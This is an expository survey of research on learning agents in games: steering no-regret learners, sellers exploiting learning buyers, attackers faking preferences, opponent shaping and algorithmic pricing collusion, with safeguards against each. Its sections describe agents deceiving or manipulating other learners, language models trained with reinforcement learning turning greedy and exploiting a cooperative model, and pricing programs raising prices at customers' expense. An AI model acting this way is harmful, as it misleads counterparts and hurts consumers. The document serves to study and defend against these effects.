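During the first 500 rounds, the total for left rises to 50 and the total for middle falls to −500. Once the optimizer switches to bottom, middle is the best reply, but its total takes 500 rounds to recover. Meanwhile, the learner moves from left to right, which benefits the optimizer. The optimizer averages 0.8 a round, and this average approaches 1 as the learner's payoff of 0.1 shrinks and the game gets longer.

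The learner has no regret because it earned 0 and no single action played throughout would have earned more. Always playing middle or always playing right would also have earned 0, and always playing left would have earned −450. But the learner would have earned 450 more by playing middle in the last 450 rounds. Regret does not capture this loss because it compares the learner only with a single action played throughout.

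### Selling to a learning buyer

Braverman, Mao and colleagues (2017), in *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer*, had already found a similar effect in auctions. They were interested in online advertising, where an earlier study had found that bidding on Bing was largely consistent with no-regret learning.

In their example, a seller offers one item per round. The item is worth 0.25 to the buyer in half the rounds, 0.5 in a quarter of them and 1 in the rest. A fixed price earns the seller at most 0.25 a round on average, or 300 over 1,200 rounds. Suppose the seller instead gives the item away for 600 rounds and then charges 1. The buyer uses a mean-based algorithm and keeps a separate total for each value.

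| Value to the buyer | Gain per free round | Gain per round at a price of 1 | When the buyer stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.75 | after round 800 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | at the end |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | never |

The gains from the free rounds keep the buyer bidding long after the price has risen above the item's value. The seller makes a sale in every round from 601 to 800 and in about half the rounds after that, and earns 400. By offering more choices of bid, a seller can collect almost the item's full value (600 here) from a buyer using any mean-based algorithm. If the buyer never bids above the item's value, the seller earns less but can still make 350.

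### What the manipulator needs

Steering takes a long time to become worthwhile. Until round 800, two thirds of the way through, the seller has earned less in total than it would have with a fixed price. If the buyer leaves before then, or starts again with an empty record, the seller would have done better to keep the price fixed. The optimizer in the previous example is 100 points down after 550 rounds and breaks even only after 600.

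The seller does not need to know the buyer's exact algorithm or, in Braverman and colleagues' full scheme, how often each value occurs. But the timing of these schemes depends on how long the game will last. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis cite work on contracts with learning agents in which uncertainty about the game's length reduced the manipulator's advantage.

Finding the best plan can also be very hard. In *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners*, Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026) prove that no efficient method can always come close to the best plan against a mean-based learner in general-sum games, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. This holds even if the optimizer knows both players' payoffs and the learner's rule. The result gives learners limited protection, because it concerns the hardest games, and the two-stage plans above needed only simple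 arithmetic. Reinforcement learning researchers also train agents to influence how others learn, which they call opponent shaping.

### Learners that resist steering

Swap regret, a stricter measure, captures the learner's loss in the top-and-bottom game. For each action the learner played, it compares what the learner earned in those rounds with what another action would have earned. The learner played right in 450 rounds, and playing middle in those rounds would have earned it 450 more in total, so its swap regret is 450. Deng and colleagues prove that if a learner's swap regret per round goes to zero, the optimizer cannot average more than the Stackelberg value in the long run. A known method converts any no-regret algorithm into one whose swap regret per round also goes to zero. If the learner has only two actions, ordinary no-regret learning is enough to guarantee the same limit on the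 optimizer.

Braverman and colleagues give the buyer a similar defence, a modified algorithm that also compares the buyer's results with what it would have earned by bidding as if the item were worth less. In the example, a buyer who values the item at 0.5 would have earned more by bidding like one who values it at 0.25 and stopping after round 800. Against this algorithm, the seller can do no better in the long run than charge the best fixed price.

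These defences assume the optimizer may know everything about the learner. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (2025) considers an optimizer that has to explore to find out what it needs to know. The learner can then give up some payoff, within a regret budget it sets itself, to play against the optimizer's exploration.

### Attackers that fake their preferences

In a security game, a defender divides limited guards among several targets, and an attacker observes how likely each target is to be guarded before choosing which to attack. Scheduling systems at Los Angeles airport and the US Coast Guard use models of this kind. A defender who does not know what the attacker wants can try to learn it by testing different allocations and seeing how the attacker responds. But *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (Gan, Guo and colleagues, 2019) shows that the attacker can gain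 by responding as if it wanted something else.

In their example, the defender has one guard for two targets, A and B. A successful attack gives the defender a payoff of −1 and the attacker a payoff of 3 at A or 1 at B. A failed attack gives both sides 0.

| Attacker's behaviour | Chance of a guard at A | Chance of a guard at B | Defender's payoff | Attacker's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 75% | 25% | −0.25 | 0.75 |
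| Acts as if A and B are equally valuable | 50% | 50% | −0.5 | 1.5 |

The attacker strikes A in both cases. The defender cannot detect the deception from the attacker's choices, because an attacker who really valued both targets equally could choose the same way.

Gan and colleagues prove that an attacker free to imitate any preferences can always do best by leading the defender to its own maximin strategy, the one with the highest guaranteed payoff, which the defender could have worked out without learning anything about the attacker. *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (Birmpas, Gan and colleagues, 2020) extends the analysis to all finite games in which one player commits first and the other responds. The second player can efficiently compute which preferences to fake, but cannot push the first below its maximin payoff. A deceived defender may therefore gain nothing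 from learning, but unlike the learner in matching pennies, it does no worse than if it had played safe. This assumes that the deceiver keeps up the pretence after the learning ends.

The defender can respond by committing in advance to a policy, a rule for turning what it learns into an allocation. Suppose it announces that if the targets seem equally valuable to the attacker, it will guard A 50% of the time and B only 49%. To keep up the pretence, the attacker now has to strike B, where it earns about 0.5. It would earn 0.75 by being honest, so it no longer gains from this lie. The defender loses little, since an attacker who really values both targets equally will succeed 51% of the time instead of 50%.

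If the defender has a finite list of possible attackers, Gan and colleagues can compute the best policy efficiently. For other cases, they propose a rule that makes the outcome of a lie less predictable. When several targets look equally good to the attacker the defender thinks it faces, the rule induces an attack on each with some probability, with higher probabilities for attacks that harm the defender less. In randomly generated games, ignoring deception did little harm unless the possible attackers included one whose interests were exactly opposed to the defender's. When the list included such an attacker, the others could gain by imitating it, and the defender lost much more. The best policy then recovered much of the loss, and the simpler rule usually recovered some of it.

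A good policy is harder to find outside security games. In *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games*, Gan, Xu and colleagues (2019) prove that even approximating the best policy within any meaningful ratio is NP-hard. They also give an example in which deception helps both sides. In a prisoner's dilemma where the first player commits before the second responds, both normally defect and get −2 each. If the second player convinces the first that it prefers mutual cooperation, both cooperate and get −1 each.

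### Misleading one's own agent

People can also gain by giving false information to an agent that learns on their behalf. Advertisers, for instance, often enter their goals into a program that then bids for them. Kolumbus and Nisan (2022), in *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, show that owners can often do better by entering a false goal, even though the program tries to maximise whatever they enter. The false goal changes how the program plays, and the other programs learn to respond to that change.

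In one of their examples, agents for two competing firms decide how much to sell. In larger units, the price is 24 minus total sales, and each unit costs 12 to make. Each firm's owner tells its agent what a unit costs. If both agents use no-regret algorithms, their average play approaches the Nash equilibrium for the costs they were told.

| Costs the owners declare | Sales of firms 1 and 2 | Real profits of firms 1 and 2 |
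|---|---|---|
| 12 and 12 (the truth) | 4 and 4 | 16 and 16 |
| 9 and 12 | 6 and 3 | 18 and 9 |
| 9.6 and 9.6 | 4.8 and 4.8 | 11.52 and 11.52 |

The profits match those in the earlier example of a firm that underestimates its effect on the price, and for the same reason, but here the owner knows the true cost and gives its agent a false one. When both owners lie, each does best against the other by declaring a cost of 9.6, and both earn less than if they had told the truth.

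Mutual manipulation does not always hurt both sides. In a variant of matching pennies, one owner can raise its average payoff from 1/5 to 1/3 by lying alone, but if both owners choose their best lies, both get the same payoffs as if they had been honest. In another game, one owner has an action that is best whatever the other does. By telling its agent otherwise, that owner can commit the agent to a different action, which leaves both owners better off. To choose a good lie, an owner must know enough about the other side's payoffs to predict where the agents' play will settle.

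### Designing the players' conjectures

A third party can also choose what the players believe. In *Steering Noncooperative Games Through Conjecture Design*, Morri, Le Cadre and colleagues (2025) propose that a coordinator pick a desirable outcome and give each player a conjecture about how the others will react to that player's actions. The coordinator designs the conjectures so that the players' best choices lead to that outcome and each conjecture correctly predicts what the others do at that outcome. The result resembles Wellman and Hu's conjectural equilibrium, except that the coordinator selects the beliefs.

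In one example, two players share a resource. Each player's payoff is the logarithm of the product of the amount it takes and the amount left over, so it rises with both. The table uses a resource of 12 units and adds a harmful conjecture for comparison.

| Each player's conjecture when it takes one more unit | Amount each takes | Amount left | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| The other's amount stays the same | 4 | 4 | 16 |
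| The other also takes one more | 3 | 6 | 18 |
| The other takes half a unit less | 4.8 | 2.4 | 11.52 |

The first row is the Nash equilibrium. With the conjecture in the second row, which Morri and colleagues use, both players take less and do better. The third row shows that a coordinator with a different aim could use the same method to make both worse off. Because their predictions come true in every row, the players cannot use them to tell whether the coordinator is helping.

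The coordinator needs to know how each player's payoff depends on everyone's actions to design the conjectures. Players may also refuse to accept beliefs from a central authority. Morri and colleagues therefore suggest a version where the coordinator gives each player only a target payoff, and the players work out their own conjectures. The coordinator still needs to know the players' payoff functions to set the targets, and removing this requirement remains an open problem.

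Requiring conjectures to predict the outcome accurately may not be enough. In a simple zero-sum game, Morri and colleagues found conjectures that met this requirement but made the intended outcome a poor choice for the players. They also had to require that each conjecture correctly describe how the other player's best response would change.

The conjecture that helps the players share the resource does not meet this stronger condition, and a player could discover this by experimenting. If one player took 4 units while the other kept to 3, the first would see that the other had not followed. The first player's product would rise from 18 to 20, and the other's would fall to 15.

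## Learners that treat other learners as fixed or naive

Learners can also mislead one another unintentionally. Many learning rules assume that the other players are fixed, or that they learn in a simpler way than they do. This turns a game into an ordinary optimisation problem, but the assumption is false whenever two such learners play each other.

A simple case is a biology book whose price on Amazon peaked at about $23.7 million in 2011. About once a day, one bookseller's program set its price at 0.9983 times its rival's, and the rival's program then set its own at 1.2706 times the first bookseller's. Either rule would be harmless if the other price stayed fixed, but together they raised both prices by about 27% a day, enough to take a $100 book past $23 million in 52 days.

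Learning programs usually move in smaller steps, but they can fail in the same way. In plain gradient descent, each player repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that would most reduce its loss if the others stood still. Suppose one player chooses *x* and wants *xy* to be low, while the other chooses *y* and wants *xy* to be high. The equilibrium is at *x* = *y* = 0. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (Letcher, Foerster and colleagues, 2018) shows that two plain learners circle this point and move further away with every step. With a step size of 0.1, their distance from it grows about 145-fold in 1,000 steps.

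### Predicting the opponent's next step

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, proposed a rule, known as LOLA, that takes the opponent's learning into account. Let *θ*₁ and *θ*₂ be the numbers that describe the two players' strategies, and *V*₁ and *V*₂ their expected payoffs. A plain learner changes *θ*₁ to increase *V*₁(*θ*₁, *θ*₂). A LOLA agent changes it to increase

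*V*₁(*θ*₁, *θ*₂ + Δ*θ*₂), where Δ*θ*₂ = *η* ∇₂*V*₂(*θ*₁, *θ*₂).

Here Δ*θ*₂ is the step that a plain learner with step size *η* would take next, and ∇₂ is the gradient with respect to *θ*₂. Since this step depends on *θ*₁, the agent can choose its strategy partly to influence what the opponent learns.

Foerster and colleagues tested the rule in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, each player gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the other gets −3. Plain learners nearly always ended up defecting. Pairs of LOLA agents usually learned tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move.

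| Learner | Its payoff per round against a plain learner | Its payoff per round against a LOLA agent |
|---|---|---|
| Plain learner | −1.99 | −1.54 |
| LOLA | −1.28 | −1.04 |
| Second-order LOLA, which assumes that its opponent uses LOLA | −1.46 | −1.17 |

When two LOLA agents meet, each wrongly assumes the other is a naive learner. They earn −1.04 each, whereas a second-order agent playing a LOLA agent models its opponent correctly but earns only −1.17. The agents with the wrong model do better here, but the comparison covers only one game and one step size.

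LOLA also needs to know the opponent's parameters. Foerster and colleagues tested it without this knowledge in a game where two agents collect coins and each harms the other by taking coins of the other's colour. Agents that knew each other's parameters took their own colour about 80% of the time. This fell to about 60% when they had to estimate the parameters from past play. Agents that ignore colour would be expected to take their own 50% of the time.

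### Two agents that each expect the other to yield

Letcher and colleagues constructed a game in which the same wrong assumption hurts both players. Two people sit on a tandem bicycle facing opposite directions and pedal with forces *x* and *y*. They want the forces to cancel out, but each finds it easier to pedal forwards. Their losses, which they try to minimise, are

*L*₁ = (*x* + *y*)² − 2*x* and *L*₂ = (*x* + *y*)² − 2*y*.

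Each plain learner pedals harder when *x* + *y* is below 1 and eases off when it is above 1, so the players settle at *x* + *y* = 1, where their losses add up to 0.

Now suppose that both use LOLA with a step size of 0.1, and write *s* for *x* + *y*. Player 1 expects player 2 to reduce *y* by 0.2(*s* − 1), which would bring the sum to 0.8*s* + 0.2. An extra unit of *x* raises this predicted sum by only 0.8, so pedalling harder looks cheaper than it is. Player 1 minimises (0.8*s* + 0.2)² − 2*x*, and stops adding force when

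1.6(0.8*s* + 0.2) = 2, so *s* = 1.3125.

Player 2 reasons in the same way. Their losses now add up to 2*s*² − 2*s*, or about 0.82.

At this point each player expects the other to ease off by 0.0625, but neither does. The error persists because the learning rule has the assumption built in and never compares the predicted step with the real one. Both players could see at every step that their prediction was wrong, so this is not a self-confirming equilibrium.

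Against a plain learner, the prediction would be correct and the LOLA agent would benefit greatly. The sum would settle at about 1.12. The LOLA agent would then increase its force by about 0.024 at every step while the plain learner reduced its own by the same amount, so the LOLA agent's loss would fall without limit. Either player therefore has a reason to adopt LOLA if the other has not.

The exact figures depend on the version of the rule. Letcher and colleagues used an approximation that settles at *s* = 4/3, with an average loss of 4/9 for each player. They show that this version leaves both players worse off at any step size. Smaller steps reduce the harm, but very small steps make learning very slow.

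### Stable opponent shaping and consistent LOLA

Letcher and colleagues trace the failure to the term in the update through which the agent tries to influence the opponent's step. An older method, LookAhead, predicts the opponent's next step but treats that step as fixed. LookAhead converges to the right point in the tandem game, but its agents mostly defect in the prisoner's dilemma.

Letcher and colleagues' remedy, stable opponent shaping, gives the influencing term a weight between 0 and 1. The weight falls when the term would pull strongly against LookAhead's step, and also when the plain gradients are close to zero, meaning the players are near a resting point of the original game. They prove that, with small enough steps, players who start close to a stable resting point converge to it. In simulations, the method brought the average loss in the tandem game back to 0 and cooperated about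 as well as LOLA in the prisoner's dilemma. Each agent still assumes the other is a plain learner, but that assumption affects its steps less where it would do damage.

Another approach is to correct each player's belief about the other. If both use LOLA, each could assume that the other does. But both would then be using second-order LOLA while assuming that the other uses ordinary LOLA, so each would be wrong again. The table continues this reasoning for the tandem game with a step size of 0.1.

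| What each player assumes about the other | *x* + *y* at rest | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| Stays fixed | 1 | 0 |
| Is a plain learner | 1.31 | 0.82 |
| Uses LOLA | 1.12 | 0.27 |
| Uses second-order LOLA | 1.19 | 0.45 |
| Uses the same rule (the limit of this sequence) | 1.17 | 0.40 |

With larger steps the sequence may have no limit. Willi, Letcher and colleagues (2022) prove in *COLA* that it diverges in the tandem game at a step size of 1. Their method, consistent LOLA, avoids the sequence by training neural networks to find two update rules that correctly predict each other.

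Willi and colleagues prove that correcting LOLA's wrong assumption about its opponent is not enough to prevent its failure in the tandem game, although researchers had suspected that this assumption was the cause. In the last row of the table, each player is right about how the other will respond, and their losses still add up to 0.40. Each correctly expects the other to yield a little under pressure, so both apply pressure. The wrong belief therefore accounts for about half of the original loss of 0.82, and the rest comes from both players trying to influence each other. The two owners who both gave their agents false costs had a similar problem.

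In the game with losses *xy* and −*xy*, the linear form of consistent LOLA also converges at any step size, while LOLA and stable opponent shaping diverge at step sizes above 1. Willi and colleagues also tested a game in which one player proposes to split $10 either equally or 8 to 2, and both get nothing if the other player refuses. Of the methods they compared, only consistent LOLA reliably reached the equal split at high step sizes. But the method needs full knowledge of both players' payoffs and parameters, and they tested it only in small two-player games.

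### Methods that assume less about the opponent

Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, replace the assumption about the opponent's learning rule with a weaker one. They assume that the opponent tries to maximise its own return and is more likely to choose actions that it expects to pay well. Their method uses advantages, which measure how much better an action is than the agent's average in the same situation. It replaces the agent's own advantage *A*₁ at time *t* with

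*A*₁(*t*) + *βγ* [Σ *γ*^(*t*−*k*) *A*₁(*k*)] *A*₂(*t*),

where the sum runs over earlier times *k*, *γ* discounts the more distant past and *β* sets the strength of the effect. If the interaction has gone well for the agent, the extra term favours actions that help the opponent. If it has gone badly, the term favours actions that hurt the opponent. Agents trained in this way play something close to tit-for-tat in the prisoner's dilemma. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives the formula for more than two players.

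Duque and colleagues prove that the extra term is zero at a Nash equilibrium, so it does not push players away from one as LOLA can. This includes bad equilibria such as mutual defection in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where the term would not push two agents towards cooperation.

The same problem affects language models. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, trained several open models with ordinary reinforcement learning in a prisoner's dilemma and two games about dividing items. The models had learned cooperative habits from human text and earlier training, but they became greedy in all three games. Some could then exploit GPT-OSS-120B, a larger OpenAI model that was running with little reasoning and cooperated too readily.

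Models trained with Advantage Alignment cooperated with each other and stopped cooperating with greedy partners. A plain learner trained against a frozen copy of one of these models failed to exploit it. Training with Advantage Alignment used both players' rewards, which competing companies would probably not share, but the finished model does not need them.

Some methods make no assumption about the opponent's learning rule and reward an agent for its total payoff over many of the opponent's updates. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) tests this with two copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model. One copy updated after every 20 rounds and treated its opponent as fixed, while the other updated only after every 100 rounds. The slower copy learned to steer the faster one, to its own advantage in competitive games and to the benefit of both in cooperative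 ones. But the method requires one player to learn more slowly than the other, so the two players cannot both use it on each other.

Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, remove this requirement as well. Their agents play half of their training games against other learning agents and half against simple fixed strategies drawn at random. Nobody tells an agent whom it is facing, so it must work this out and adapt during each 100-round game. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, these agents learned to cooperate. The agents learned to defect when the researchers told them who their opponent was or removed the fixed strategies from training.

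Weis and colleagues explain the result in three steps, each of which they tested separately. Varied opponents teach an agent to adapt within a game. An agent that adapts can be extorted by an opponent that makes cooperation the agent's best reply and takes most of the gain. When two agents that have learned to extort train against each other, each pushes the other towards cooperation. In the test of the second step, a new agent trained against a frozen adaptive agent learned to extort it, so adapting within a game does not protect an agent if only its opponent continues to learn. They have shown the full effect only in the prisoner's dilemma.

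### Sellers that leave out their competitors

In the tandem game the players' errors harm the players themselves. When sellers make a similar error, they can gain at their customers' expense.

Many pricing programs try different prices and learn which earns the most, as if the seller had no competitors. Hansen, Misra and Pai (2021), in *Algorithmic Collusion*, cite a 2016 estimate that only 2.4% of sellers of best-selling products on Amazon used pricing algorithms that accounted for competitors' prices. Some researchers had hoped that ignoring competitors would do little harm, because the sales data already reflect them.

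Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt (2015), in *Learning and Pricing with Models That Do Not Explicitly Incorporate Competition*, studied two sellers who each repeatedly fit a model that leaves out competition to their own prices and sales. Depending on what the sellers know and how they estimate, prices can converge to the Nash equilibrium or to the level that maximises joint profit. Prices can also end at many other points, depending on where the sellers started, as in Wellman and Hu's market. In some of these cases both sellers earn more than they would at the Nash equilibrium.

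Hansen and colleagues explain how prices can rise, using an example in which each seller's sales are

0.48 − 0.9 × (own price) + 0.6 × (rival's price)

and production costs nothing. The Nash equilibrium price is 0.40, and the price that maximises joint profit is 0.80. If the rival's price does not vary with the seller's own, the seller correctly learns that raising its price by one unit costs it 0.9 units of sales. But if both sellers always raise and lower their prices together, each gains 0.6 from the rival's increase whenever it loses 0.9 from its own. As Hansen, Misra and Pai (2020) note in an appendix, the seller then estimates a loss of only 0.3. Customers seem much less sensitive to price than they are, so the seller charges more.

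The table shows where prices settle if the sellers' experiments remain correlated to a given degree.

| Average change in the rival's price when the seller's own rises by 1 | Estimated loss of sales | Price | Sales per seller | Profit per seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.144 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.171 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.80 | 0.24 | 0.192 |

In the last row, customers pay twice the competitive price and buy a third less, while each seller's profit is a third higher. Either seller could raise its profit further, to 0.256, by cutting its price to 0.53 while the rival stayed at 0.80. Neither seller has evidence of this, because whenever it tried a lower price, its rival was trying one too.

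### Why the experiments become correlated

The sellers in this model do not communicate or see each other's prices. They both use a standard algorithm called UCB, short for upper confidence bound. In its basic form, it gives each price a score,

average profit so far + √(2 ln *t* / *n*),

where *t* is the number of rounds so far and *n* is how often the seller has charged that price. It then charges the price with the highest score. The second part of the score is a bonus for prices the seller has rarely tried.

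UCB makes no random choices except to break ties, so two sellers with the same records will choose the same price. When sales vary little by chance, sellers who charge similar prices see similar profits and go on to test similar prices. Large chance variation makes their records diverge, and the prices they test then diverge too.

Hansen and colleagues simulated two million rounds with 91 possible prices. When profit varied randomly by up to 10 in either direction, the average price stayed close to the Nash level of 0.40. When it varied by at most 0.1, the average price was statistically indistinguishable from 0.80. The share of simulations in which the two prices ended within one cent of each other rose from 3% to 69%. The main result held with a different demand model and with another algorithm of the same type.

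Two further simulations support this explanation. In one, both sellers charged a random price in 1% of rounds and otherwise charged whatever had earned the most on average. Prices stayed near 0.40 however small the chance variation was. In the other, one seller used UCB and its rival instantly matched every price. The outcome was the same as under a monopoly at every level of variation. A seller who understood the mechanism could therefore use price matching to steer a rival that ignores competitors.

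### Correlated experiments or learned retaliation

High prices can also result from the threat of retaliation. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues simulated sellers that used Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning, and could see each other's past prices. These sellers also learned to charge more than the competitive price without communicating. When the researchers forced one seller to cut its price, the other cut its price too, and prices then gradually recovered. This is closer to what economists usually mean by collusion, because the threat of retaliation makes undercutting unprofitable. Sellers with correlated experiments have made no such threat, and undercutting would be profitable for them.

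Hansen, Misra and Pai discuss work by Brown and MacKay in which firms know the true demand but do not all update their prices at the same time. This difference in timing can also keep prices away from the Nash level, even without wrong models or punishment.

Evidence from real markets does not show which explanation is right. Hansen and colleagues reanalysed Amazon data and found correlations between sellers' prices that are consistent with their simulations. But the prices could also move together because sellers' costs change together, or because one seller deliberately follows another.

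Researchers also disagree about how often correlated experiments would raise prices in practice. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* concludes that the risk is often overstated. It proves that mean-based algorithms, which a patient opponent can exploit, reliably converge to the Nash equilibrium in a standard model of price competition. In simulations, prices stayed above the equilibrium level only when every seller used the same version of certain algorithms, such as UCB, and the effect disappeared as the number of sellers grew.

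*Naive Algorithmic Collusion* (2024), however, finds that a small difference between two sellers' algorithms, or a little randomness in how they break ties, may not be enough to prevent high prices. The two results are compatible if only large differences stop the experiments from being correlated. The risk would then be greatest in a market with few sellers who all use the same pricing software.

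One way to tell the explanations apart is to repeat Calvano and colleagues' test by forcing one program to cut its price for a single round. The other program will cut its own price in response if it has learned to retaliate, but if it ignores competitors, it will only record a slightly lower profit for the price it was already charging. The remedies also differ. If each seller tested prices at random and independently, it would no longer mistake the effect of joint price changes for the effect of its own price on sales, but this would not necessarily stop sellers that had learned to punish price cuts.

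## Safeguards and what they guarantee

Random price tests correct one error in a seller's model. An agent that does not know how its model of other agents might be wrong needs protection that works whatever those agents do.

### Playing an equilibrium strategy

In a two-player zero-sum game, an agent can ignore its model and play a Nash equilibrium strategy, which earns at least the value of the game on average against any opponent. But it wins less from weak opponents than it could, by an amount that depends on the game. The near-equilibrium strategy that Timbers and colleagues tested took 87% of the possible winnings in the bluffing game Liar's Dice, but only 30% in Leduc hold'em.

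With three players the protection disappears, even if the payoffs still add up to zero. Suppose three players each show heads or tails. If one differs from the other two, that player pays 1 to each of them; otherwise nobody pays. The equilibria include all three showing heads, all three showing tails, and all three tossing a coin, and each player's expected payoff is 0 in each of these.

| Agent's strategy | Others both show heads | Others both show tails | Others differ |
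|---|---|---|---|
| Always heads | 0 | −2 | +1 |
| Coin toss | −1 | −1 | +1 |

An agent that always shows heads loses 2 a round if the other two have settled on tails. Tossing a coin limits the average loss to 1 a round, and no strategy guarantees a smaller loss. The other two don't need to conspire to cause this loss, because once both show tails, each earns an average of 0.5 a round from the coin-tosser and would do worse by switching alone.

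In a two-player general-sum game, an equilibrium strategy can do badly if the other player makes a mistake. Suppose two firms can each join a shared project or do safe work that pays 2. If both join, each gets 3, but a firm that joins alone loses 10. Joining is an equilibrium strategy, but it pays less on average than safe work if the partner stays out more than one time in 13.

*Safe Equilibrium* (2022) proposes that each player assume its opponent will play the most harmful strategy with probability ε and best-respond otherwise. Here a firm would join only if it set ε below 1/13, so the protection depends on choosing ε well. Damer and Gini's *Safely Using Predictions in General-Sum Normal Form Games* lets the agent set both its confidence in a prediction and the risk it will accept. But an agent may not be able to guarantee itself much in such games. A driver who picks a side of the road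 by tossing a coin is guaranteed an average payoff of 0.5, while drivers who share a convention get 1.

### Risking only what the opponent has given away

*Safe Strategies for Agent Modelling in Games* (McCracken and Bowling) deals with opponents that an agent cannot model by limiting the agent to ε-safe strategies and varying ε as play continues. *Safe Opponent Exploitation* (Ganzfried and Sandholm, 2015) showed that an agent can sometimes exploit its opponent without risking the value of the game in expectation. Researchers had conjectured that this was impossible, according to *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (Jeary and Turrini, 2023).

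The agent keeps a budget *k*, which starts at zero. In each round it plays the strategy *s* that scores best against its model among those with exploitability of at most *k*. If the opponent then plays *o*, the agent updates the budget:

*k* ← *k* + *u*(*s*, *o*) − *v*.

Here *u*(*s*, *o*) is the payoff averaged over the agent's own random choices, so the budget measures how far the agent is ahead of the value of the game, not counting its own luck. The budget never falls below zero, because *s* cannot lose more than *k* relative to the value. The agent's expected total after *T* rounds is therefore at least *Tv*.

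The budget can only start to grow if the opponent makes a move that earns less than the game's value against the agent's equilibrium strategy. Ganzfried and Sandholm call this a gift. Rock-paper-scissors has no gifts, because rock, paper and scissors all earn exactly 0 against uniform play. Even if the opponent always plays rock, the budget stays at zero and the agent has to keep playing uniformly.

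Lucky wins don't count towards what an agent can safely risk. Suppose the agent plays rock, paper and scissors with equal probability in the first round, and switches to always playing paper in the second only if it won. It wins the first round a third of the time, and an opponent who expects paper then plays scissors. Over the two rounds, the agent loses a third of a point on average.

Any attempt to exploit an opponent in rock-paper-scissors therefore carries some risk. If the agent plays paper with probability *q* and otherwise chooses uniformly at random, it gains 0.1*q* a round against the 40–30–30 opponent but risks losing up to *q* a round against another. To gain 0.01 a round, it has to risk losing 0.1. A restricted Nash response improves this ratio but cannot remove the risk.

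Suppose the opponent has a fourth move, "fumble", which loses 1 to everything. One fumble raises the agent's budget to 1. The agent can then play paper for one round, or give paper an extra weight of 10% for at least ten rounds. If it plays paper and the opponent plays scissors, the budget returns to zero and the agent has broken even overall. An opponent who fumbles on purpose to lure the agent away from uniform play can therefore win back, on average, no more than it gave.

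The method needs an accurate value of the game. An agent that underestimates the value by 0.05 a round will record a gift of 0.05 every round from a perfect opponent, and after 20 rounds it will calculate that it can safely risk 1. Hidden cards are another difficulty, because the agent often can't tell whether a fold was a serious mistake or sensible.

Jeary and Turrini point out that the method has worked in small games where the equilibrium is known, but that programs for no-limit hold'em have only an approximate equilibrium. They adapt the idea of safety to agents that start from such an approximation.

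### Robust responses in large games

Restricted Nash responses, which hedge between the opponent model and an opponent who can play any strategy, require the agent to solve the whole game. Milec, Kubíček and Lisý (2024), in *Continual Depth-limited Responses for Computing Counter-strategies in Sequential Games*, compute them during play instead. Their program looks a limited number of moves ahead and uses a value function to estimate what the rest of the game is worth if both sides play it well. It can respond to a new opponent model without retraining the value function.

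The parameter *p*, the probability that the imaginary opponent must follow the model, now also limits the risk. Let *G* be the agent's gain over the value of the game against the model, and ε its exploitability. In the modified game, an equilibrium strategy of the original game would earn at least *v*, so the robust response must too:

*p*(*v* + *G*) + (1 − *p*)(*v* − ε) ≥ *v*, and therefore ε ≤ *Gp*/(1 − *p*).

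The agent risks at most its expected gain when *p* = 0.5, and up to nine times that gain when *p* = 0.9. Milec and colleagues prove the same bound for their method, with added terms for errors in the value function. Because *G* is the gain against the model, the bound also loosens if the model includes weaknesses that the opponent doesn't have.

Looking only a few moves ahead makes it harder to measure the risk. When a program solves the later part of a game separately, it must represent how the opponent could have played earlier. Standard methods do this accurately for an agent that plays an equilibrium strategy, but not for one that deviates to exploit a model. In a small coin game where an agent that deviated could actually lose 3, one standard method estimated the loss at 3.5 and another at 2. Milec and colleagues address this by keeping all the parts of the game already solved. The amount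 of computation then grows with the square of the game's length, which is manageable in poker but not in a long game such as Stratego.

In Leduc hold'em, the method could win more than half as much from weak opponents as a best response would, with almost no exploitability. This was more than twice what the best-suited equilibrium strategy could win from them. With *p* = 0.5, exploitability rarely reached a tenth of the gain. But with an imperfect value function and an opponent close to equilibrium, exploitability sometimes exceeded the gain.

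Milec and colleagues also tested an unprotected version in no-limit hold'em. Given Slumbot's strategy, it won 1,774 a hand, compared with 1,388 for local best response and 1,259 for a trained exploiter. The approach can therefore find large weaknesses in a full-sized game, but the test didn't measure how safe the protected version would be there.

*Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* (2024) sets a less demanding standard, called adaptation safety. It requires only that adapting to an opponent not make a strategy more exploitable, because any practical strategy for a large game is already somewhat exploitable. An agent that meets this standard can still be as exploitable as the strategy it started with.

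### Checking each strategy before playing it

In Li and Huang's method, published in July 2026, the agent plays a strategy only if its calculated exploitability is within a set budget, so a wrong opponent model can reduce the agent's winnings but cannot make it exceed the budget.

In a test on Leduc hold'em with a budget of 0.15 chips a hand, the agent eventually won an average of 0.209 chips a hand against 24 flawed opponents. A best response to each opponent's real strategy would have won 1.169, so the agent gave up more than four fifths of the possible gain.

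The budget helped much more against adversaries. One opponent played a best response to the agent's current strategy in every hand, and the agent lost about 0.014 a hand with the budget and 1.79 without it. Another opponent showed an obvious weakness, then switched to a best response once the agent tried to exploit it. Against this opponent, the agent lost 0.009 a hand with the budget and 1.25 without it.

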